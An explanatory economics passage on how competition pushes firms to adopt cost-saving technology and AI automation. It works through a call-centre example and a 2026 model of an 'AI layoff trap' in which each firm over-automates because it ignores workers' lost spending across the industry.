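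Competition can also make firms cut costs even when doing so earns them little. Suppose every call centre charges $6 a call and spends $5 on it. A new tool lowers the cost to $4, all the centres buy it, and competition lowers the price to $5. Each centre again earns $1 a call, so a survey would show no return to the tool. But a centre that had not bought it would earn nothing. Such copying may be why firms that use technology to raise revenue do better in some studies. Mithas and his co-authors suggested in 2017 that rivals find these strategies harder to copy, according to the University of Maryland.

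In this example, competition forces every centre to handle calls for $4, but a manager who fills the spare hours with new calls survives as well as one who cuts staff. There may not be enough new calls for every centre, though. If they all open on Sundays, some will have idle agents and have to let people go, whatever their managers believe.

A 2026 model describes a different way in which competition could lead to too many layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts all the firms in the industry. Each firm automates this share of its jobs:

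Share automated = (s − ℓ / N) / k

Here s is the saving from replacing one worker, ℓ is the spending the industry loses as a result, and N is the number of firms. The cost of fitting AI to a job rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to k for the hardest. If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit, they would count all of ℓ instead of ℓ/N.

Suppose there are seven firms, a worker earns $50,000, and AI does the same job for $15,000, so the saving per job, s, is $35,000. A dismissed worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost pay elsewhere and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry's lost sales per dismissed worker, ℓ, are $17,500. Each firm counts only its own one-seventh share of that loss, $2,500. If k is $50,000, each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although the firms as a group would do best if each automated 35 per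 cent.

| What the firms do | Change in a firm's profit, per original worker |
|---|---|
| **All seven automate 35%** | +$3,060 |
| **All seven automate 65%** | +$810 |
| **One stops at 35%, the other six automate 65%** | −$1,440 for the one that stops |

This result contradicts the argument that competition would end the practice. The practice lowers every firm's profit, but it survives because any firm that gave it up alone would earn even less. More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost spending. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem, because firms would have a reason to break any voluntary agreement.

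In this model, each firm would automate 65 per cent of its jobs even if its rivals automated none. Rivals' layoffs lower a firm's profit but don't change its best choice. The basic model also fixes how much each firm produces, so managers can't choose to use AI to serve more customers instead.

The size of the effect depends on how much workers spend in their own industry. Half their income is far too high a figure for a single industry, because payments staff don't spend half their pay on payment fees. If the figure were 2 per cent, ℓ would be only $700, and competing firms would automate 69.8 per cent of their jobs, compared with 68.6 per cent for firms acting together. So the model is much more convincing as a warning about many industries automating at once than as an explanation of why one call centre copies another.
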